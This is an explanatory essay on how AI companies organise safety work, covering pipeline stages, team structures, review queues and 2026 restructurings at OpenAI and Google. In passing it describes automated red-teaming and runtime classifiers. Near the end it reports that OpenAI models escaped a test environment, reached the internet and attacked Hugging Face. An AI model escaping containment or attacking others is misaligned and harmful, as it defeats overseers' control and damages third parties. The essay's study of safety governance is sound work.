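# Leading engineering teams on AI safety work: how it is organised and where it fails

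## The people and stages involved in making a model safe

At a company that builds machine-learning products, AI safety work means finding out what harm a model could do and reducing it, both before release and while customers use the model. A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions. Some people choose its training data, others train it, and others attack it to see what goes wrong. A product team turns it into something customers use and is responsible for the launch date. The technical lead is the engineer or manager responsible for one team's technical work and for coordinating it with the other teams.

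Outsiders know this work mainly from companies' accounts of their own process, reports on models and job adverts. An advert is decent evidence of which duties a company thinks belong together, but not of how well anyone carries them out. Researchers have also interviewed practitioners, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews half a decade of these studies, which tend to be small. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), for example, draws on interviews in 2022 with 11 people who build recommender systems (the software that picks the next video or product). It charts the stages of their work and the outside teams they dealt with.

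Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot that answers health questions. A user writes that her asthma has been getting worse since the morning and that she can no longer finish a sentence. The chatbot lists the warning signs correctly, then tells her to rest and see a doctor if she is no better tomorrow. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), from the New York hospital system Mount Sinai, reports a similar failure in ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool from OpenAI. In one asthma scenario, the tool identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

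### From data to monitoring

Engineers begin by gathering a very large body of text, and safety work at this stage mostly means removing parts of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate passages, which a model is prone to memorise, and running automated filters against personal data and "not safe for work" content. Beam's developers plan to add filters for individual harms in later models.

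*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested more targeted filtering on models trained for the purpose. In one version, a blocklist flagged suspect documents and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) decided which of them to remove. This removed just under 5% of the documents used in the last stretch of training. The researchers preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and they replaced what they removed with documents the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.

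Filtering would do little for the asthma patient, because the company wants its chatbot to know medicine and no filter can easily remove the habit of false reassurance without also removing medical knowledge. The data engineers pass on the cleaned text and, if they are careful, a record of what they removed.

Research engineers, who build and run the training and evaluation of models, then carry out the first large training run, in which the model learns to predict text. Much of the safety work that affects this run has already been done on the data. The run produces a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. It can write fluently about asthma, but nobody has yet trained it to deal with a patient.

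Post-training shapes how the model behaves. Engineers give the model example answers to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), then let it produce its own answers and reward the better ones (reinforcement learning). Beam's makers trained one copy of their checkpoint on data about the principles the model should follow, and put another through large-scale reinforcement learning. They then trained a final model to combine the first copy's behaviour with the second's abilities. This lets safety specialists work for a while without interfering with other teams. But customers receive a model that neither line of training produced by itself, so somebody has to test the final model's safety behaviour again.

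At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the Safeguards team relies on other people at this stage. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team discusses with the fine-tuning teams what Claude should and shouldn't do, and tells them about the faults it finds. The fine-tuning teams can then change the reward model, which scores answers during training. A quicker fix for a model already in use is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Safeguards also consulted ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, about conversations on self-harm, so that Claude would neither refuse to talk nor misread what the person meant.

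After post-training, the company tests the candidate model. An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Anthropic's evaluations cover clear violations of its usage rules, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Models grade the answers, and people check the grading. A red team works more freely, deliberately attacking or provoking the model to find harmful behaviour before others do.

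Part of that attack is now automated. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* used automated attackers to test 15 models. Each attacker opened with a plausible health request and adapted its next message to the model's reply, until the model broke a rule or the attacker ran out of attempts. The people responsible for the next stage receive scores from all this testing. For a fault like the asthma answer, they also receive the conversation and a judgement of how bad the fault is.

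At the launch review, named people decide whether the company may release the model. *Program Manager, Safety*, an OpenAI job advert, describes someone who tracks risk tables, mitigations, monitoring plans and decision points from a product's first scoping until after its launch. Reviewers can approve a release with conditions. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its staff concluded that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, they built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts showing signs of misuse.

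After release, the work shifts to safeguards, the measures around a model that limit misuse or harm. Anthropic runs classifiers over conversations as they happen. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Staff can warn or ban the account. Some misuse shows up only across many conversations, so Anthropic also summarises individual interactions and looks for patterns in the summaries.

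Monitoring staff send what they learn back to the training stage. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* lists the duty of reporting abuse patterns to research teams, who use them to harden models in training.

### Who does the work

Companies seldom publish how they grade their staff, but the duties in their adverts give a fair idea.

Research engineers get credit for improving models. OpenAI's job posting *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Health* is for someone who would work on the kind of answer the asthma patient received. This person chooses the problem, designs the measure, runs the experiments and carries the work through to "a measurable improvement in the models and products we actually ship". A fix that only stops one rare answer probably looks modest by that standard, unless someone has built a measure that shows the improvement.

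Red teamers get credit for finding weaknesses. In *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026), Anthropic seeks someone to imitate a determined attacker who chains several weaknesses together, and expects applicants to have a public record of discoveries. The red teamer also works with product, engineering and policy teams to turn findings into improvements, but depends on those teams to make them.

Safeguards engineers build detection and enforcement systems. OpenAI's *Software Engineer, Safety Engineering* describes building platforms that measure risk and enforce safeguards on models in use, which is much the same job as in Anthropic's advert. Anthropic's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) while using little computing power and leaving harmless conversations alone. These goals conflict, and an engineer who tightens a filter to catch more harm will usually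 catch more harmless conversations too.

Policy specialists write the rules that everyone else uses to decide whether something is a fault. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, User Well-being* role involves drafting usage policies, designing evaluations and reviewing flagged content; Anthropic prefers candidates with an advanced degree in a field such as clinical psychology or social work. A good rule is one that engineers and reviewers apply in the same way. For the health chatbot, a policy specialist with medical advice would have to set the rule that a person who cannot finish a sentence needs an ambulance now.

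The product manager decides what the product should do and gets it to customers. OpenAI's *Product Manager, ChatGPT Healthcare* covers the work from early prototype through launch and adoption, with the aim of improving quality, trust and business impact. The duties include safety, since the products are to be "useful, safe, and scalable". However, everyone sees a missed launch date on the day, while the company may never learn that a patient waited too long for care.

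The technical lead's work differs from safety research, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because companies combine them. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research* sets research goals and personally drives new research, but also coordinates with policy and other teams. A safety researcher wants to know whether a few hundred answers written by doctors would teach a model to send asthma patients to hospital without sending everyone who has a cough. The lead has to find out who will collect those answers, which training run has room for them, who will repeat the tests afterwards, and whether the product manager knows the date may move, none of which requires new ideas about how models learn.

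Some companies give much of the coordination to a programme manager, who does no research. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, AI Safety & Safeguards* covers milestones, dependencies and the balance between risk, usefulness and speed. Anthropic's *Technical Program Manager, Safeguards* includes driving the go/no-go decisions on launch day.

Pay may indicate the standing of this work. OpenAI has advertised $162,000 to $240,000 a year for its safety programme manager, $441,000 to $490,000 for its healthcare product manager, and $460,000 to $555,000 for the lead who also does research. The adverts are undated and the jobs differ in seniority, and salary is a rough guide to authority. Still, the programme manager who keeps the safety review moving may have to argue for a delay against someone who earns nearly twice as much or more.

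### The asthma answer, team by team

Two weeks before launch, the invented company's red team tries 40 versions of the asthma conversation and gets the dangerous advice in nine of them. These numbers are also invented. The team has done its job well. It writes up the finding and moves on to the next topic on its list.

The post-training lead estimates that a proper repair will take three weeks. Doctors have to write better answers, engineers have to train the model on them, and testers have to check that the chatbot hasn't started sending people with mild colds to hospital. The team would have to take that time from work it had promised to somebody else. A safeguards engineer can offer a classifier within four days that spots descriptions of an emergency and adds an instruction to send the user for help. In trials it catches six of the nine conversations. It misses the other three because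 the users describe their symptoms too vaguely, and it also fires when people ask about an attack they had last year. The product manager has promised the launch date to a group of hospitals.

The red team found the fault but bears none of the burden of repairing it. Post-training gives up staff and computing time, safeguards deals with more false alarms, and the product team delays its release. If each team does what its managers reward, the likely result is the four-day filter and a note to look at the model later, even though nobody is being careless.

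A partial safeguard can also work less reliably when the risk is higher, which is worse than just missing some cases. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health to direct users in high-risk situations to a suicide crisis line, but the Mount Sinai researchers found that the alert appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm.

The teams may not even agree that there is a fault. The Mount Sinai researchers wrote 60 scenarios, had three physicians set the right level of urgency for each, and varied the circumstances to make 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in more than half of the cases that the physicians considered emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), by a different group, tested six leading models on the same 60 cases in four formats. On the four cases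 behind the emergency figure, the failure rate was 17% with the original test's exact layout, 21% when the case came as a natural message but the model had to answer with a letter, and 50% when the models answered in free text.

In every free-text failure, the model advised the patient to get care the same day, which the scoring placed one step below an emergency. Many free-text answers also made the advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, which a single-turn test cannot follow up. The researchers concede that their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it is scored. The reply therefore weakens the headline figure but does not show that the advice was safe, because same-day care can still be too late for someone who is struggling to breathe. At the invented company, a product manager could cite the 17% and a red teamer the 50%, and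 both figures would be real.

A repair may not last, either. In *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals tested models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, and reviewers found 20.1% of 1,504 answers inappropriate. Those models are long out of date, and so is that rate, but the comparison between versions is still useful for planning a fix. Updated models answered inappropriately 21.5% of the time on prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately. Somebody therefore has to keep the asthma test and run it on every later checkpoint, even after the red team has moved on.

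### Product harms and severe risks

The asthma answer is an example of a product harm, which comes from people using or misusing a product. Other examples are biased answers and fraud. Severe risks come from dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and from models that act without permission. Different teams often handle product harms and severe risks, though how those teams are arranged varies between companies.

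At OpenAI, a team called Integrity handles misuse across the products. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Sensitive Deployments* lists it as a partner of Safety Systems, the group responsible for much of the testing and safeguards work. A separate research role, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety Training and Evaluations*, covers harmful actions by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). The researcher investigates incidents and turns real failures into repeatable tests. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company's research teams handle possible future risks, such as models that do AI research on their own, while Safeguards tests policy topics with outside experts.

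The split exists for sensible reasons. A doctor can judge the asthma answer within minutes. To test whether a model gives real help towards a chemical weapon, Anthropic works with government bodies and private industry, and the people who can design such a test are rarely the people who know about asthma.

In practice, work on present-day harms overlaps with work on severe risks. In the recruiting post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, the Safeguards team describes its field as present-day and near-future harms but seeks specialists in dangerous capabilities. By then, Anthropic had put Claude 4 Opus under the stricter precautions that its safety framework (a company's published rules on which capabilities require which precautions) called for, and Safeguards had to build the classifiers. Cybersecurity also belongs to both areas. OpenAI's *Product Policy, Cyber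 Policy Manager* is a product-policy job on a severe-risk subject, and its holder has to help defenders use the same abilities that attackers want.

Both kinds of problem also end up with the same few people. A dangerous result in a cyber test and a dangerous asthma answer may each need a place in the next post-training run and a share of the computing power for classifiers. A rule will usually cover the cyber result already, because safety frameworks tie precautions to capabilities. Often no such rule covers the asthma answer, and its priority depends on who argues for it.

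## Placing safety staff: one central team, embedded staff, or both

How hard a safety specialist can push to fix the asthma answer depends on whose team she is on. If the product manager writes her annual review, she will hesitate to ask for a three-week delay. In a separate group, she can ask without risking her promotion, but she may hear about the launch too late for the request to help.

Companies mostly use one of three arrangements. A central safety team has its own management and serves several product or research teams. Embedded safety specialists work inside one of those teams and report to its manager. In the mixed form, specialists work day to day with a product team but report to a manager in the central team.

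Most research on these arrangements consists of interviews with people who work on fairness and "AI ethics", and much of it predates the current generation of models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* covers 161 studies published up to August 2025, of which 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interview studies are good at showing how an arrangement goes wrong for the people working in it, but they can't show which arrangement makes products safer. Product managers might also describe some of the same events differently.

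### A central team

The head of a central safety team sets its priorities and writes its members' performance reviews. A specialist who finds a serious fault therefore gets credit from a manager who wanted her to find it. This makes her judgement fairly independent, but getting anyone to act on it is harder.

For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people working on AI ethics at eight US companies between February and July 2023. One had belonged to a team with its own engineers, designers and product managers but no product, so its members had to go round the company looking for products to work on. The product teams that agreed to work with ethics staff were often those where somebody already cared about fairness, so the products that most need a review may well belong to managers who never ask for one.

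To win support, several of these teams chose to work on the most widely used products, the easiest fixes and whatever was causing a public crisis. That may help a team survive when budgets are tight, but it can leave out rare, serious harms such as the asthma answer.

What one specialist in a central team learns soon reaches the others, but it reaches the rest of the company best through shared tools. Some of the teams that Ahlawat and her co-authors studied built measures of fairness or toxicity into their company's platform for A/B tests, which give two versions of a product to different users and compare how they respond. Engineers then saw the safety figure beside the business figure without having to bring in a specialist. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025), based on an assessment of semi-independent business units, also reports that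 staff were more likely to use resources built into platforms they already worked with. In several organisations, by contrast, group-wide charters served mainly as reference documents that nobody could enforce. Even a well-placed tool has limits. One interviewee in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said of a fairness measure that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

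Central teams most often fail because they are brought in too late. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with people working on AI ethics. They reported that product teams often consulted them after training a model and just before releasing it, by which point suggestions about the training data are almost useless.

Signs of this usually appear before it becomes a habit. Product teams set a launch date before the first safety meeting, or don't tell safety staff the date. Safety staff's access to the product also gets worse. One specialist whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed couldn't get a test connection that behaved like the real product, and had to write scripts to scrape the product's output. When safety staff have to study their own company's product from the outside, the lead should raise this with the product team's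 manager at once.

### When the central team becomes a queue

A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. "It's not possible for small teams to keep on auditing the entirety of products," he said. He was right about the workload, but he wasn't a neutral source, because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

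A simple formula shows why. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose a central team can complete 5 reviews a week on average:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

"Time in the system" includes both the wait and the review. If 4 requests arrive each week, a product team gets its result after an average of 1/(5 − 4) = 1 week. The last column of the table applies if the company splits its reviewers and requests equally between two separate queues.

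| Requests per week | Average time in the system | Average number of reviews waiting or under way | Average time with two separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 week | 4 | 2 weeks |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks | 9 | 4 weeks |
| 4.8 | 5 weeks | 24 | 10 weeks |

Requests rise by a fifth between the first row and the last, and the delay becomes five times as long. The review itself takes one working day on average in every row, and the rest of the delay is waiting. A manager who sees that the team is busy 80% of the time may decide that it can take on more work, but that extra work causes most of the delay.

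The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently of each other, and that the team takes them one at a time from one queue. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. The result is a long-run average. If arrivals reach or exceed capacity, the backlog keeps growing. Real requests tend to bunch before big launches, which makes waits longer than the formula gives.

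A lead can use the same arithmetic to find remedies. With 4.8 requests a week, raising capacity from 5 reviews to 6 cuts the average turnaround from five weeks to a little over four working days. Making review times more uniform also helps, even if the average review gets no faster. With capacity still at 5, the average turnaround would fall to 2.6 weeks if every review took exactly one day. The lead can also reduce the number of requests for review by letting low-risk products pass with a short checklist.

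The last column is an argument against embedding people, because with separate queues one half of the team can sit idle while the other has a backlog. But specialists who already know a product don't have to spend the first morning learning how it works. At 4.8 requests a week, each half would only have to work 4% faster to match the single team's average of five weeks, compared with 20% faster at 4 requests a week. So splitting an overloaded team adds less delay than it seems to, provided that the specialists save time by knowing the product.

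The lead should record the time from request to result, and also watch for product teams that stop asking. Fewer requests shorten the queue, so the recorded times can improve because teams have given up.

### Embedded staff

An embedded specialist takes her priorities from the product or research team's manager, who also writes her review, but she is present when the team decides what to build. *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 practitioners and five workshops, with 23 participants from 17 companies in total. One product manager brought her whole team together to work out how the model's false alarms and misses would affect its users. At every step, product staff set a fairness requirement and engineers had a guideline for meeting it. An outside reviewer with a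 queue of 24 products couldn't work this closely with each team.

Embedding safety staff causes trouble at the annual review, because the product team's measures may not reflect the value of their work. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Those embedded in product teams often had to express their work in the team's standard measures, such as clicks, new users or the rate at which customers leave. Suppose the health chatbot's team counts the minutes users spend with it. An answer that tells the asthma patient to call an ambulance ends the conversation, so by that measure the specialist has made the product worse.

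In the same interviews, 14 of the 26 interviewees worked alone on responsible AI, and 11 volunteered time outside their official jobs. Companies have created more dedicated roles since then, but they have been slow to reward the work. Participants in the 2023 study by Deng and colleagues said most of their organisations left fairness work out of annual evaluations. An engineer at a start-up that sold advice on responsible AI used her spare time to write an introductory course on fairness, and the company made it standard material for new employees.

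Embedded specialists get to know one product very well, but their knowledge tends to stay within that product's team. Two of them may find the same weakness in a model that both their teams use, and each may patch it without telling the other. Frequent reorganisations make this worse. An intern who spoke to Ali and colleagues had three managers in three months and couldn't find out what earlier staff had learned. Knowing that might have kept him from repeating their projects.

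Safety staff are least independent when they are embedded in a product team, even if everyone is honest. An embedded specialist shares the team's deadline and eats lunch with the people whose work she would hold up. This arrangement typically fails when she gradually becomes an ordinary member of the team. She spends more of her week on features, and she raises her objections in private, where nobody writes them down. If her written objectives for the year don't mention safety, this has probably already happened. A lead can also ask when she last disagreed with a release. A year without a disagreement might mean that the product is safe, but it is worth checking.

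### The mixed form

In the mixed form, the central manager writes the review after asking the product lead for an opinion. The two managers have to agree on priorities, preferably in writing. Some of the ethics teams interviewed for *Minimum Viable Ethics* assigned a contact person to each product team, drew up working agreements, and tried performance goals shared by both teams. At the invented health company, both managers might be responsible for the share of emergency conversations in which the chatbot tells the user to call an ambulance, with a limit on how often it gives that advice to people with a cold.

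Without such an agreement, each placement has to be worked out from scratch. One applied scientist described several embedded projects at a company with fairly established practices. The specialists joined each product at a different stage, and how much they could see and what resources they had also varied.

The specialist reports problems in the product to the central group and brings back tools and test results. Her pay no longer depends on the launch, though she still has to work beside people she has annoyed. The usual problem is that she has two bosses. Each assumes the other is looking after her, or the central manager pulls her out to deal with a crisis elsewhere and the product team stops keeping a place for her. Early signs are that the two managers disagree about her most important task, or that her calendar is full of both teams' meetings.

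A product team may not want help from a specialist placed next to it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on fieldwork inside one technology organisation during part of 2023. The researchers sat in on governance and project meetings and interviewed two of the governance team's champions and three data scientists. They began by studying the organisation's responsible-AI tools, but found that the project teams' detachment and resistance was a more pressing problem than any flaw in the tools. The researchers stress that they studied only one organisation, and the fieldwork took place about two years before publication.

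Software companies have a cheaper version of the mixed form, the security champion, who is usually a developer who stays in the product team and takes on security as an extra duty. According to *Secure Software Engineering in the Financial Services* (2021), an interview study, champions are the first people developers ask about security. They also review code and keep in touch with the security team. This arrangement suits AI safety because it needs few experts.

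There is little evidence that security champions make software safer. *Evaluation of Security Training and Awareness Programs* (2021) recommends a way to test this, which is to check whether staff behave more securely in departments with more champions relative to their size. That comparison could mislead, because departments that already care about security probably volunteer more champions.

*Security Incentivization* (2026) measured the effect of rewards rather than champions. Teams with incentives tied to automated security scans produced code with a significantly lower density of issues than a control group. The researchers want to see the result repeated in professional settings with larger samples, and a team paid according to scan results may fix only what the scanner detects. Still, the experiment gives a lead some reason to change a champion's objectives and rewards as well as her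 title.

### Reporting to the head of research

In a central or mixed arrangement, the safety manager has to report to someone. People argue most about whether that should be the head of research, who runs the teams that train the models. OpenAI's merger of safety and research in 2026 has made the argument topical.

The main argument for embedding safety staff in research is access. The head of research controls computing time, the training schedule and early checkpoints. A safety manager who attends the weekly research meeting can ask for a place in the next post-training run before the schedule is full, and her own staff may be able to fix the problem. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, since measurement doesn't interfere with anybody's goals. One interviewee thought that product teams would choose a quick patch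 nine times out of ten if the responsible-AI staff weren't involved.

But the head of research usually gets credit for producing a more capable model on time, and would also set the safety team's budget and write its manager's review. A worrying test result could then be softened before it reaches the chief executive, even if nobody lies. The embedded staff who had to present their work in terms of clicks in 2019 show how people end up working to their team's measure of success. They worked in product teams, so applying the point to research is an inference, though a reasonable one.

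A separate reporting line doesn't by itself give a safety team influence. At one company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, an applied scientist from an ethics team was called in to reduce the harms of a major launch and was told that the product would ship in three months whatever the team found.

Other managers have biases too. Several interviewees in the same study found that legal requirements persuaded product teams better than any other argument, which might favour placing safety under the legal department. But staff whose goals had shifted towards compliance complained that other work, such as explaining a model's decisions to users, had lost resources. A legal department's concern about the asthma answer would depend on whether it expected a lawsuit.

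The two sides disagree about whether access or candour will fail first, which depends on the job. People who build filters, write training examples and repair models need access most, so they should probably report to research. People who judge whether a model is too dangerous to release need to be able to give an unwelcome answer. They should report to somebody who doesn't get credit for finishing the model, and the company should guarantee them early checkpoints and a direct route to the chief executive. Under this division, the people judging models may lose touch with how they are made, a problem that red teams share.

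A small company may have too few safety staff to divide. It can keep them all under research and have someone outside research approve the safety manager's pay and any decision to dismiss her. She should also be able to send test results to the chief executive without anyone editing them first.

### Choosing an arrangement

At a company with one product, safety specialists should sit with the people who build it, but the company still has to decide who writes the specialists' performance reviews. With a handful of products and enough specialists, having both a central team and embedded staff is usually worth the extra meetings.

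A company with dozens of products will not find a specialist for each. A central team can build its tests into tools that everyone uses and send its own people to the riskiest products. It can also add its checks to an existing procedure. A data scientist in the study by Deng and colleagues had proposed a fairness checklist several times, and the company had rejected it each time. A colleague suggested adding the questions to the privacy assessment that every product team already had to complete before launch. People in other teams then began to ask how they could work on fairness, though the data scientist doubted that the approach would last without resources from senior management.

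When a mistake would be very hard to undo, its severity matters more than the number of products in deciding where to place safety staff. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, a central team's independent judgement is worth some delay and duplication. For most product harms, an embedded specialist who understands the users will do more good than a more independent specialist on a central team.

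Scarce expertise favours a central team, because one specialist can then serve several products. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reports that many studies found responsible-AI teams severely understaffed, and that companies assign engineers and data scientists first to core model development. Start-ups find it even harder to support the work. A company that can spare only a little of an expert's time should use it early, before a product manager has promised customers a delivery date. In *Making the Right Thing* (2025), practitioners assessed several ideas for AI products together before anyone had begun to build them, and rejected some mainly on ethical grounds.

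Suppose the invented health company has the chatbot, an appointment planner, a billing assistant and four safety specialists. The chatbot is the product whose wrong answers can kill someone, so two specialists could sit with its team and report to a central safety manager. The third could maintain shared tests for all three products and train a champion in each of the other two teams. The fourth could judge the results before each release and report to someone outside research and product. If the planner later starts advising patients on how soon they need to be seen, one of the four will have to move to the planner team.

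## How the large AI companies have arranged their safety teams

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, which brought the people who judge its models closer to the people who train them. Google, by contrast, prepared that summer to move about 90 people who assess AI risks out of the division that builds its models.

Outsiders know about these changes mainly from former employees, short official statements and journalists with sources inside the companies. Organisation charts would settle some of the disagreements, but companies rarely publish them.

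### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

At the end of 2023, OpenAI divided its safety work roughly by how soon the danger might arrive. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing models and products, and Superalignment worked on safety for future models far more capable than people, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. A third team, Preparedness, covered the models in between. It tested whether OpenAI's newest models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and designed precautions.

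OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, giving it four years and promising it a large share of the company's computing power to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In May 2024 both left, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its broader research (Fortune, 2024).

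Other people were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that summer that about 30 people had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, the industry's term for AI that can do most of what people can) and only about 16 remained. He thought they were "individually giving up" rather than acting together. His figures imply a loss of nearly half. They are one former employee's estimate, made after he left, but the loss would be serious even if he was off by several people.

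A smaller team, AGI Readiness, advised on whether OpenAI and the rest of the world were prepared for such systems. Its head, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI moved the team's members to other teams.

Mission Alignment had started the month before. Its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, which is to make sure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its leader was Joshua Achiam. OpenAI disbanded it early in 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and moved its seven employees to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist" and then left the company in July. (Platformer's columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor.)

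OpenAI didn't dismiss most of these people, and some probably carried on with much the same work. But each closure removed a manager who was responsible only for that team's subject, and outsiders couldn't tell who had taken over the responsibility.

Preparedness outlasted these three, but its leadership changed. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research at OpenAI in July 2024. By early 2026, OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness.

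### OpenAI merges safety with research, July 2026

On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarises the memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, became Vice President of Research and Safety. Saachi Jain would be interim head of safety systems and report to Glaese.

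Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and ran Safety Systems from 2024. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) lists Heidecke's work as model alignment, reward systems based on written rules, and the evaluations for dangerous capabilities. So at least some of Preparedness's testing overlapped with his department before the merger. The press reported that he left after the reorganisation, but that doesn't establish that he left because of it.

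Chen said OpenAI made the change because it was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made its safety work harder to coordinate. Zeff, who broke the story, reported Chen's statement to Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

The argument from access is that a safety manager who helps write the training schedule can see problems coming. If OpenAI produces models more often without adding reviewers, for example, the queue for safety reviews will grow. The manager can also ask for fewer models, but she now reports, through her own manager, to Chen, whose department produces them.

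A commentary on the merger, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, argues against it. It treats the reporting line, from the safety teams to Glaese and from her to Chen, as more important than the number of safety leaders who have left. The concern is reasonable, although Glaese ran alignment before her promotion. Two research executives now stand between Jain and the rest of OpenAI's leadership. OpenAI has not made public whether either of them can change a test result before it reaches that leadership, which matters more than their titles.

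The merger may also be a smaller change than it first appeared. Stan counts it as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Chen had been gaining responsibilities since at least March 2025, when OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025) announced wider roles for him and two other leaders. Judging how much independence Safety Systems lost in July would require knowing whom Heidecke reported to just before then.

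### The dispute over Preparedness

In mid-August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process* (Dent, 2026), senior staff in separate teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk, and the company described the change as streamlining ahead of a public share offering. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, Adnkronos' Italian summary of the same report, adds that Scandinaro was staying at OpenAI to focus on AI systems that improve themselves.

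"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, a technology news site. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin added this response above her original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), which she left unchanged, and conceded that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same denial word for word, so both articles report a single statement.

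The two accounts agree that the work continues and that different senior people lead it for different subjects. OpenAI's statement adds that they all report to Jain, and the Financial Times does not appear to have contradicted that.

The two accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. OpenAI named a manager above the subject leads but did not name a head of Preparedness, although Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* had noted in July that the company still had one. If Scandinaro has become the lead for self-improvement, both accounts could be describing the same event. A journalist who learns that the team's head now covers one of its three subjects might write in good faith that the team no longer exists, while an executive who sees the same specialists doing the same tests might sincerely say that it does.

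Who combines the results matters more to the people doing the work than the name does. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. Jain presumably does, but she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work, so she has less time for this than a full-time head of Preparedness would.

Shortly before the reported break-up, OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack was a cyber risk, but the escape was a problem of control, which might belong to the lead for self-improvement, to an alignment team or to whoever runs the test environment. If each lead assumes that the escape belongs to somebody else, the division by subject leaves nobody dealing with it. A single team could make the same mistake, but its members would probably discuss the incident in the same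 meeting.

### Google moves a team out of DeepMind

Google's change came during a wider reshuffle at DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models. Demis Hassabis stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive in early August 2026, a move covered in Time's *Inside Google DeepMind's Reshuffle After CEO Demis Hassabis Steps Aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the division's chief technology officer, was to become its senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026).

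At the end of the month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that an AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs group, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. The team assesses the risks of Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a pseudonymous article on a Russian technology site.

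DIGITIMES reported that people inside Google worried the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear of losing access. These were predictions made before the move took effect. The people making them knew how the team got hold of models, but some may also have disliked the change for ordinary reasons, such as getting a new manager.

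Outside DeepMind, the team will probably hear about new models later, but it ought to be more independent of the people who build them. However, global affairs staff have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and a bad test result makes that harder. Like a manager who wants to release the model, the team's new manager may therefore prefer favourable results.

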